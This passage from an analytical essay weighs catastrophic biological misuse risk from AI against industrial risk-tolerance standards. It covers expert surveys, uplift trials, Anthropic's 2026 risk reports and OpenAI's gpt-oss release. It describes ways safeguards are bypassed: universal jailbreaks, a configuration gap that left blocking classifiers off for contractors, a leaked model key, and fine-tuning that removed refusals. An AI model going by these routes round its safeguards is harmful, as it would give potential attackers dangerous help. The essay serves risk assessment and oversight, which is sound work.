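| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with mitigations | 0.4% |

Under the package of mitigations, developers keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and the law requires companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

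Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025.

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A model that lets half of all non-experts make influenza is surely more alarming than one that does well on a written test, yet the median expert gave it a slightly lower risk, 1.25 percent rather than 1.5 percent. People find it very hard to distinguish between such small probabilities, so this difference is not a sound basis for an argument.

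### A model of the lone attacker

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, divides the problem into six quantities. He considers only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with a known virus. These are his central estimates today, with arrows where AI that could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning would change them:

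| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the other practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who would try in a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti puts the chance that an attack starts an epidemic at 20 percent and the average death toll at 2.5 million. Multiplying the central estimates for each group and adding the results gives a yearly risk of about 0.16 percent today and 1.1 percent with AI help. His simulations, which allow for uncertainty in each quantity, give 0.15 and 1.0 percent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

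Nearly half of the increase in risk comes from the last row of the table, where Righetti assumes that more people will try once success looks easier. That is plausible, but he has almost no data on it. If the number of people who try stayed the same, the central estimates would give about 0.7 percent with AI help instead of 1.1 percent.

The 90 percent interval for the risk with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, and for expected deaths from 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own figures. Their medians were similar but a little lower, with the risk rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. They had read his draft first, so their agreement supports his figures less than independent estimates would. Righetti also worked on the institute's survey and used some of its answers in his model, so his estimate and the survey's aren't independent.

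Cyberattacks are common enough to give analysts a better starting point. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first models the risk in each attack scenario without AI. It then adjusts the estimates according to how well AI models perform on two hacking benchmarks, and runs the results through a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. The analysis separates changes in the number of attacks, their effectiveness and their targets. Language models supply many of the estimates in place of human experts, which makes the figures easier to update but adds another source of error. The method also assumes that benchmark scores are evidence of what people can do with a model, and a laboratory trial has cast doubt on that assumption for biology.

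### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 77 to use both the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

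Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a laboratory virus.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. Sixty-nine percent of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without AI, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

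So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. The expected success rates were 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might practise for longer, but would have to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, whereas the researchers supplied both to the participants.

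The result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it. Their median forecast was 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it, and the virologists were the least accurate. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasters indicated that it would rise to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without.

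The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025 and are far behind those on sale in late 2026. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that four new frontier models appeared during the trial. He proposes a new trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and he considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. He accepts that a company might take somewhat more risk between trials, but only if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten the model's safeguards.

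### How much would ALARP require companies to spend?

The survey has enough numbers for a calculation like the one for the chemical plant. Take the scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. This is a hypothetical level of ability, well beyond what the trial found. The mitigations cut the yearly risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, and every epidemic in question kills more than 100,000 people. With HSE's figure of £2,264,000 per death and a disproportion factor of 10, that gives:

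- Expected deaths averted: 0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 a year
- Safety benefit: 850 × £2,264,000 = about £1.9 billion a year
- Spending required before anyone could refuse: about £19 billion a year

ALARP would then require companies to consider further measures. With the mitigations in place, AI still adds 0.1 percentage points to the baseline. A new safeguard that removed a tenth of that increase would avert ten expected deaths a year, and companies would have to adopt it unless it cost more than about £226 million a year.

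These figures are minimums because they assume 100,000 deaths, the smallest epidemic the survey counts. At Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths, the same mitigations would avert about 21,000 expected deaths a year and justify 25 times the spending. The value placed on a life has a much smaller effect, since Righetti's American figure of $8.75 million would raise the justified spending only a few times over.

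### The limit for disasters

HSE would consider cost only after establishing that the risk was below its upper limits. The risk to individuals is well below the limit. An extra 0.1 percent annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people means 100 expected deaths a year among about 8 billion people. The average person's risk would be 1 in 80 million a year, well inside HSE's broadly acceptable band. Even if the epidemic killed 2.5 million people, that risk would be about 1 in 3 million.

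The limit on societal risk gives the opposite answer. HSE's Canvey Island criterion is 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths. To apply this to larger disasters, suppose that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, N. Since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01, the limit becomes

0.01 ÷ N per year.

For 100,000 deaths, the limit is one in ten million a year. The risk that AI adds after mitigation is 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the limit. On this reading, developers could not justify the release by showing that the next safeguard was too expensive.

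The limit may be the wrong criterion, because the baseline risk of 0.3 percent is already 30,000 times higher before AI adds anything. HSE wrote the limit for a single industrial activity, and an added risk of 1 in 1,000 equals the combined risk from 10,000 separate sites that are each exactly at the limit. AI serves far more people than a chemical plant, so there is a case for allowing it more risk. But someone would have to justify an allowance 10,000 times larger, and no public authority has tried to.

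The high baseline is also a poor excuse, because a company can decline to release a model even though nobody can close down biology. HSE intended its criterion for this kind of choice.

Choosing another country's or industry's limit wouldn't make the release acceptable either. For disasters that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that British rules on transporting dangerous substances treated 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set the limit at 1 in a billion. If both limits fall in proportion to the number of deaths, they become one in a million and one in 100 billion for an epidemic that kills 100,000. The added risk from AI is 1,000 times the higher limit.

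### A safeguard that developers don't control

The £19 billion covers a package of measures, and AI developers can provide only some of them. They can protect their models against jailbreaks and keep the weights private, but they can't make a DNA company check its customers or stop another developer from publishing its weights. Their share of the £19 billion therefore depends on how much of the benefit comes from their own safeguards.

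The survey result can't settle this because it gives only the combined effect, a reduction of about 90 percent in the risk that AI adds in this scenario. Suppose the developers' safeguards and DNA screening would each remove 70 percent of that risk alone. If the developers act first, their safeguards avert about 665 expected deaths a year, and the rule justifies about £15 billion of spending. If screening is already in place, the same safeguards avert only 185 more, and the rule justifies about £4 billion.

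Each side could therefore save money by waiting for the other. A government should require screening and then assess what developers should add. Until it does, developers should calculate the benefit of their safeguards without assuming screening, because otherwise they would be counting on a protection that doesn't exist.

### When the forecasts differ by a factor of 200

Medians do not show how much the forecasters disagree. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of the answers for the baseline risk were at or below 0.005 percent and a quarter were at or above 1 percent. These figures give an idea of the spread, but they are not strictly comparable with those from the earlier survey, because they cover outbreaks from laboratory accidents and outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people.

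If the effect of the mitigations scales with the baseline, the spending required ranges from about £320 million a year at the lower quartile to £64 billion at the upper. The lower figure is a moderate expense for a large industry, but the upper one could stop it from releasing models at all. The middle half of the forecasts alone spans a factor of 200, whereas an error of a factor of three was already a worry for the chemical plant.

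The cost test is therefore nearly useless for deciding when a developer has spent enough, but it can still show that some refusals to spend are unjustified. If a company refused a £5 million safeguard that would provide 1 percent of the package's benefit, it would be wrong at the median estimate, where the rule would justify spending £192 million. At the lower quartile, the figure falls to about £3 million, so the company would have an argument for refusing.

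The societal risk comparison is less sensitive to the forecast. At the lower quartile, the risk that AI adds after mitigation falls to about 1 in 60,000 a year, which is still roughly 170 times the extended Canvey limit. Anyone defending the release on these figures has to dispute the limit, because even dividing the forecast by 50 would not bring the risk below it.

More trials could narrow the disagreement. After the forecasters had seen the trial result and each other's answers, their estimates of outbreak risk moved noticeably closer together. But a trial can measure only what people manage to do with a model. It can't measure how many people would want to start an epidemic, which Righetti thinks will be harder to estimate than most of his other quantities. The estimate also has to allow for attackers who respond to the safeguards, a point Brown and Cox made about terrorism in general.

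### Per model, per company or for the whole industry

The survey asked about AI as a whole, whereas a release decision concerns one model. Suppose that five companies each have four models in use, and that all 20 contribute equally to the risk that remains after mitigation. The table compares each share with the extended Canvey limit. The last column uses the most favourable combination above, the lower-quartile forecast and the British transport limit:

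| Who has to meet the limit | Added risk a year at the median | Times the Canvey limit | Times the transport limit, at the lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The industry | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 17 |
| Each company | 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 | 3.3 |
| Each model | 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 0.8 |

At the median, the release fails no matter how the risk is divided. In the last column, each model passes, but the industry as a whole exceeds the limit 17 times over. A company could improve its result without making anybody safer by splitting one model into several specialised ones.

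Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators handled a similar problem with rocket launches. The regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. When they replaced these with one limit for all three, they set it at 100 in a million, so the total hardly changed. The lesson for AI is to set the total first and then divide it among models, because if a regulator gave every model its own allowance, the permitted risk would grow with each release.

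The unit also affects the cost test. The earlier safeguard, which removes a tenth of the remaining risk, justifies spending £226 million a year if the whole industry adopts it. If it costs each of the five companies £40 million, or £200 million in all, the industry has to adopt it. But if one company acts alone and 80 percent of the attackers it stops move to an equally useful competitor, that company averts only 0.4 expected deaths a year instead of two. The rule then justifies only about £9 million, so each of the five companies can calculate correctly and still refuse.

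Koessler and colleagues see a related danger in the choice of baseline, since each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Counting risk for the whole industry is the better choice, because a potential victim is exposed to all the models at once. A regulator would then have to divide the allowed risk among companies and reserve some for new ones, which would cause bitter disputes. It would also have to decide how to treat models from countries outside its control. No single developer can settle either question in its own risk assessment.

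## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports: a developer accepts its own residual risk

Anthropic decides for itself whether the remaining risk from its Claude models is acceptable, and since February 2026 it has published its reasons in regular risk reports. Each report covers all of its models together, so Anthropic counts risk for the company as a whole. Like a medical device file, the reports weigh benefits against risks, but the ratings are in words instead of numbers. In the second report, Anthropic disclosed that a safeguard central to the first report had not been running for about 50,000 people.

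### What the policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, now at version 3.4. Version 3 introduced the risk reports in February, and Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. For each threat, the company must analyse the remaining absolute risk. It must then give an overall assessment and a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether the benefits justify the risks and why.

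Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who appoint some of the directors.

The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. The extra approval is sensible because that argument is easy to abuse. But under the policy, Anthropic is expected to make the argument only when it has found the industry's absolute risk to be high. As long as the two executives rate that risk as low, they can approve the report alone.

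The February report also defines absolute risk in an unusual way, as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company with good safeguards can therefore report a low absolute risk even if its competitors have none.

### Why Anthropic dropped its earlier promise

Before February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

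Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is better for research than for releases, since a company can study a dangerous model without releasing it. The OxyContin studies show that withdrawing one product can push people towards a worse one, but a developer that relies on this effect should estimate it for the model in question, and a general policy can't do that in advance. The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul not to deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below its threshold, because that promise made no exception for what competitors do.

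In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of later changes to the policy's thresholds. He argues that a company should honour a commitment even in cases it thinks shouldn't count, because people hurrying towards a release will always find reasons for an exception. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, but wants much stronger grounds for changing them. He also thinks Anthropic's lead makes its rivals hurry, OpenAI in particular. If he is right, Anthropic's staying at the frontier helps create the race it gives as its reason for not stopping alone. Anthropic partly concedes this in its February report, which calls the acceleration of other developers a meaningful caveat to its conclusions but says acceleration could also reduce risk, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states.

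### The February case on known weapons

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* treats known chemical and biological weapons separately from new ones. For known weapons, it considers individuals or small groups with limited resources who want to kill many people, and it prioritizes diseases that could cause a pandemic.

Anthropic expects such a project to take months and a non-expert to need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or longer. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, because it makes a short lapse in the safeguards look fairly harmless. Anthropic admits that somebody might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It considers this less likely and says it would be less confident in the safeguards in that case.

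Anthropic ran an uplift trial to measure how much Claude could help someone plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had two days to write a plan. The control group could use the internet, while the others had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

| What participants used | Average score | Compared with the control group |
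|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had set the threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times the control group's score, or 70 percent. Opus 4's score was lower, but its margin of error extended to 76 percent, so the trial could not show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. This was the right way to treat an uncertain result, and a company that wanted the trial to excuse it from further work would have done the opposite.

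Calculating risk requires knowing how much Claude changes an attack's chance of success, which the ratio of scores does not measure. A plan that scores 63 percent does not have a 63 percent chance of working, and every participant made critical errors. If each of those errors would have stopped the attack, the chance of success was close to zero with or without Claude, so Claude added almost nothing to it. But a model that removed the last few errors could raise that chance sharply while adding only a little to the score. The later laboratory trial with 153 novices gives another reason for caution about inferring real ability from written plans, because AI users were no more likely than the control group to complete all the core tasks.

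The most capable model in the February report, Claude Opus 4.6, never went through the trial. Anthropic gives the stronger safeguards to any model at least as capable as Opus 4 and saves the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. Anthropic did run cheaper tests on Opus 4.6. The model scored 48 percent on multiple-choice virology questions with images, for example, compared with 22 percent for human experts. This policy saves money without leaving a strong model unprotected, but it also means that Anthropic rated the residual risk without measuring how much Opus 4.6 would help a novice.

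### The safeguards and their exemptions

Anthropic's main protection is a set of classifiers, programs that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Jailbreaks that overcome a model's trained refusals are widely available, but a jailbreak for Claude also has to get past the classifiers.

Anthropic exempts some users who need answers the classifiers would block. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people have them. Anthropic also offers a version without the classifiers to any US government user with a Secret or Top Secret clearance, on isolated government networks. Since November 2025, it has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, not to the whole organisation. This resembles FDA's decision to approve Maestro only for certain patients, and it lets vetted scientists keep most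 of the model's benefit.

Anthropic pays hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across dangerous questions generally. The hackers try to get informative answers to eight test questions, and more than 100 have been active in an average month since May 2025. Anthropic also hires firms to search criminal markets for jailbreaks. If jailbreaks sell there for more than the bounty, the company will know that hackers have a reason not to report them. The bounty and the market searches provide better evidence than a two-week test before release because they continue for as long as the model is on sale.

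The closest thing to a numerical standard in this part of the report comes from an earlier analysis, in which Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February, Anthropic knew of none in more than six months, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones its testers found privately.

That standard would still let a patient attacker get help. Someone who needed help on 30 separate days could get it within about 150 days if a jailbreak were available one day in five, or 300 days if one were available one day in ten. Anthropic replies that most jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse, which would slow the attacker further, but describes its testing of this as limited.

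The report lists eight ways an attacker might get sustained help, one of them redacted. They include buying a jailbreak, stealing an exempt user's access and stealing the model itself. Anthropic concluded that its contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible".

### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic corrected that conclusion in its *Risk Report* of August 2026. The problem was on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

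This accidental exemption covered five times as many people as the largest exemption Anthropic had deliberately granted a company. Anthropic vets exempt users by hand, but outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Many of those vendors could not have screened out even the kind of attacker the classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic thinks that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

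The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and kept the traffic out of Anthropic's logs and reviews, where the failure would most likely have been noticed.

This was a failure to check that a control was operating. On Piper Alpha, the night shift started a pump without knowing that its safety valve was missing. Anthropic likewise assumed that the classifiers were running when it rated its risk in February, while the gap was still open. In a footnote, it discussed what would happen if the classifiers went down and the model answered dangerous questions. It described this as somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, but worse, and expected such periods to be rare.

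Anthropic did have a test for this kind of fault. It regularly sent identical prompts to Claude through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and checked that the same content was blocked on all three. The test did not cover the contractors' platforms. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that it had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in the February report.

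Even a small unprotected route can add substantially to the remaining risk. Suppose classifiers stop 95 percent of attackers wherever they run, but 2 percent of attackers come in through a route without them. The share of attackers who get help rises from 5 percent to 6.9 percent, an increase of more than a third. If the classifiers stopped 99 percent, the same gap would almost triple the share, from 1 percent to about 3 percent. The better a safeguard works, the more the remaining risk depends on whether it is switched on everywhere. If attackers hear about the gap, more of them will use it and the increase will be larger.

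Any list of routes to test may be incomplete, so Anthropic could add a cruder check that compares the number of answers its models produce with the number its classifiers examine. Approved exemptions would explain part of any difference, but another 133 million unexplained answers would be hard to miss, even if nobody had thought to test the contractors' route.

### Looking for harm afterwards

Anthropic searched the old conversations once it had found the gap. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in everything people had written during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

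| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | – |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All of them |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and dangerous uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

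The result is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teaming exercises. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so the role would be good cover for someone who wanted the answers, and Anthropic itself names it as one an attacker could have used. If one of the 378 transcripts came from such a person, a random sample of 30 had only about an 8 percent chance of including it. Reading all 378 would have taken little extra work, although staff might still have struggled to tell a real attacker from a convincing tester. The search's reliability also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, which Anthropic could measure by planting test conversations.

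In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had used a flaw in the same platforms to obtain a key to its models. The key gave them access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Anthropic now rates the February risk as "low" instead of "very low". It explained that the discovery made other, similar failures more likely, a reason that does not depend on finding an attacker. This is the right lesson, because the first rating had assumed that Anthropic knew where its safeguards were running, and that assumption was wrong for almost a year.

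Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this. The Next Web notes that no competitor has released anything comparable about its own safeguards, and Mowshowitz says he would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but would not have expected Anthropic to disclose them all. A company that doesn't disclose its mistakes may have the same gap and still report a very low risk.

### How low is "low"?

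Neither report states a scale for its ratings. Mowshowitz complains that without strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium", the conclusion rests partly on impressions. One reader might call a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that Claude contributes to an epidemic killing 100,000 people "very low", while another would use the term only for a chance of 1 in 10 million. Only the lower probability is within the Canvey limit, as extended in the ALARP calculation.

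The August report does give numbers for new weapons, a threat that involves better-resourced attackers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that any one potential attacker would try to develop such a weapon at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that the weapon would then be used at 5 to 20 percent a decade. Multiplying these for ten potential attackers gives a chance of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 a decade, which matches the range he says Anthropic reached. He thinks the estimates are too low, especially for accidental release.

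Suppose such a weapon killed 10 million people, roughly the toll of COVID-19. The extended Canvey limit would be one in a billion a year. Anthropic's lowest estimate, 1 in 200,000 a year, is 5,000 times higher. That estimate covers every attacker, whether or not they use Claude, but even if Claude accounted for only 1 percent of the risk, its share would be 50 times the limit. This doesn't prove that the limit is right for AI, but it does mean that a risk described as "low" can be one that a British regulator would call intolerable if it applied the rule for chemical sites in this way.

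Anthropic's policy also attaches no new duty to a change from "very low" to "low", whereas HSE expects a company to do more about a risk that moves from the broadly acceptable band to the one above. Anthropic could fix its criteria in advance, as device makers do, by stating a range of probabilities for each rating and the action it would require. The ranges would be wide, but outsiders could then argue about whether a rating was correct.

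The thresholds for stronger safeguards are somewhat more definite, but Anthropic can rewrite them. In February, the threshold for new weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. In May, Anthropic narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, saying that this better matched the threat. The August report found that Anthropic's models might give significant uplift to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but the change came at a convenient time for Anthropic. Readers would find it easier to trust if Anthropic reported the result under both versions.

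Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, describing the model's abilities and test results, so the cards appear more often than the risk reports. Later cards have continued to apply the thresholds. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the threshold for known weapons, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for new weapons. These judgments help decide which safeguards a model needs, but they do not replace a rating of the risk that remains once the safeguards are running.

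### Benefits of the company or of the product?

FDA reviewers asked whether Maestro helped patients lose weight, whereas the February report concentrates on the good that Anthropic can do by remaining one of the leading AI companies. Anthropic argues that its position lets it develop safety methods that competitors can copy, advise governments with some authority, and put extra effort into especially useful applications. It concludes that continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do these things.

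Some of the report's examples are benefits of the product. More than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's tools for connecting Claude to scientific resources in the previous 28 days, and nonprofits get discounts of 70 to 75 percent. But the report does not measure what these users achieved or compare it with the risk from the biology help Claude gives them.

EnteroMedics could not have won approval for Maestro by arguing that the income would pay for research into safer implants. Excluding such arguments makes sense because a benefit that comes from the company's success supports almost any release that keeps the company competitive, so it can't help anyone choose between two models or between a strict classifier and a loose one. The benefit also grows with the company's influence, whether or not a particular product is worth its risk.

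Anthropic reasonably argues that it does not need a strong case for benefits while the risks are low. It says it may have to rely more on that case if the risks rise. The August report updates the case with examples such as Anthropic's delayed release of Mythos Preview and its support for some safety laws. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of these examples and can see both sides of the argument, but he points out that the company cannot be objective about whether its own existence is beneficial.

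Anthropic's reasoning about particular safeguards is closer to device practice. In February, Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to everything that might help someone develop a new weapon, because that could hold back useful medical research. A European device maker could object similarly to a control that harmed patients more than it protected them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a different choice for a later model. The company released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, then narrowed it after consulting experts. Waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

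Starting with a strict control and relaxing it as evidence arrives is a good approach to an uncertain risk. It also fits HSE's rule that a company may weaken a control when sound evidence shows the danger is smaller than people thought. But the evidence should show that the newly permitted questions are harmless, not merely that users found the old classifier annoying.

### Matching a competitor's safeguards

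One clause in the policy resembles the first step of an ALARP argument, in which a company finds out what competent firms already do. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and could match it at comparable or lower cost. But it will not necessarily delay development or release in the meantime.

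Under ALARP, recognised good practice is a minimum, so a factory can't keep running an unguarded machine while it makes a significant effort to fit the guard. The clause also wrongly compares Anthropic's costs with a competitor's instead of with the safety benefit. Suppose a competitor spends £10 million a year on a filter, the same filter would cost Anthropic £30 million because its systems work differently, and the safety benefit would be worth £20 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, ALARP would require Anthropic to spend up to £200 million, but the clause would require nothing because £30 million is not comparable with £10 million.

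Another advantage of HSE's good practice is that a regulator has examined and recognised the standard. Anthropic has to judge a competitor's safeguards from what the competitor publishes, and it decides for itself whether the evidence is strong. The clause would be much easier to apply if an outside body ran the same test on every developer's safeguards.

Under the policy, Anthropic does promise delay in two other situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its protection is at least as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress, so neither covers a weaker model that is dangerous because it gives novices expert help with biology.

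### What outsiders have checked

METR, an AI evaluation organisation, has reviewed parts of both risk reports, but not the parts about misuse. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research, which covers AI speeding up technical progress. It saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the section did not adequately support its rating of "very low". This is evidence that Anthropic can reach a reassuring rating without a sufficient argument for it, though it does not show that the weapons rating was wrong.

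*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August report's section on models that act against their developer's wishes. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

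Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 compare the misalignment section with internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes, the model produced three criticisms, including that one passage was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. This is a quick way to find omissions, but it does not replace an independent reviewer, because Mythos 5 has a conflict of interest, which its output declared.

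The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review since April 2026, but it had not requested one for the August report when Anthropic published it. The policy requires a full review only when a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information an outside researcher would need. For weapons risks, the public therefore has to rely largely on the company. Anthropic has good reasons to keep some details secret, since describing an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers, but secrecy makes it more important that someone outside the company can read the full version.

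Reading the February report would not have revealed the unprotected contractors, because it did not mention their platforms. HSE's nuclear inspectors did part of their work at the plants, where they could see whether the equipment described in the safety case was there and working. An inspector at Anthropic could have asked for a contractor's login and typed in a question that the classifiers should have blocked.

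## Open-weight releases: accepting a risk that cannot be recalled

When Anthropic found that its classifiers were not running on the contractors' platforms, it could switch them on. The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix a missing safeguard this way once it has published the weights, the files that contain the model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model privately and remove its safeguards. OpenAI and the Beijing company Moonshot AI both published the weights of capable models after testing how dangerous the models were. Both relied partly on the argument that people could already get something similar.

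### OpenAI retrains its own model for harm

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of other open models had estimated risk by measuring how often a model refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) points out that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will retrain. So the OpenAI team retrained gpt-oss themselves, assuming an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure computing budget who could modify the model but not build one of that quality from scratch.

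The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser and material on laboratory work, and in hacking, using practice challenges. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with other companies' open models:

| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
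|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on the rest | Generally the most capable, often by little |
| Biology tests by SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking challenges | Worse | No comparison |

In a harder exercise, the models had to break into a simulated network step by step. All of them scored zero unless they got hints.

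According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the "High" capability threshold in either field. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. These findings covered both absolute and marginal risk, and Wallace and colleagues write that they contributed to the decision to release.

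This was a much better test than counting refusals, but a result below "High" is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI had also placed o3 below "High", although o3 had matched the team of virologists, and the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had treated such a match as a serious warning sign. The later trial with novices suggests that the experts may have worried too much, but OpenAI did not have its results in August 2025.

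Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself. They acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that they did not put back the dangerous material OpenAI had filtered out before training.

### Moonshot takes out the hacking material

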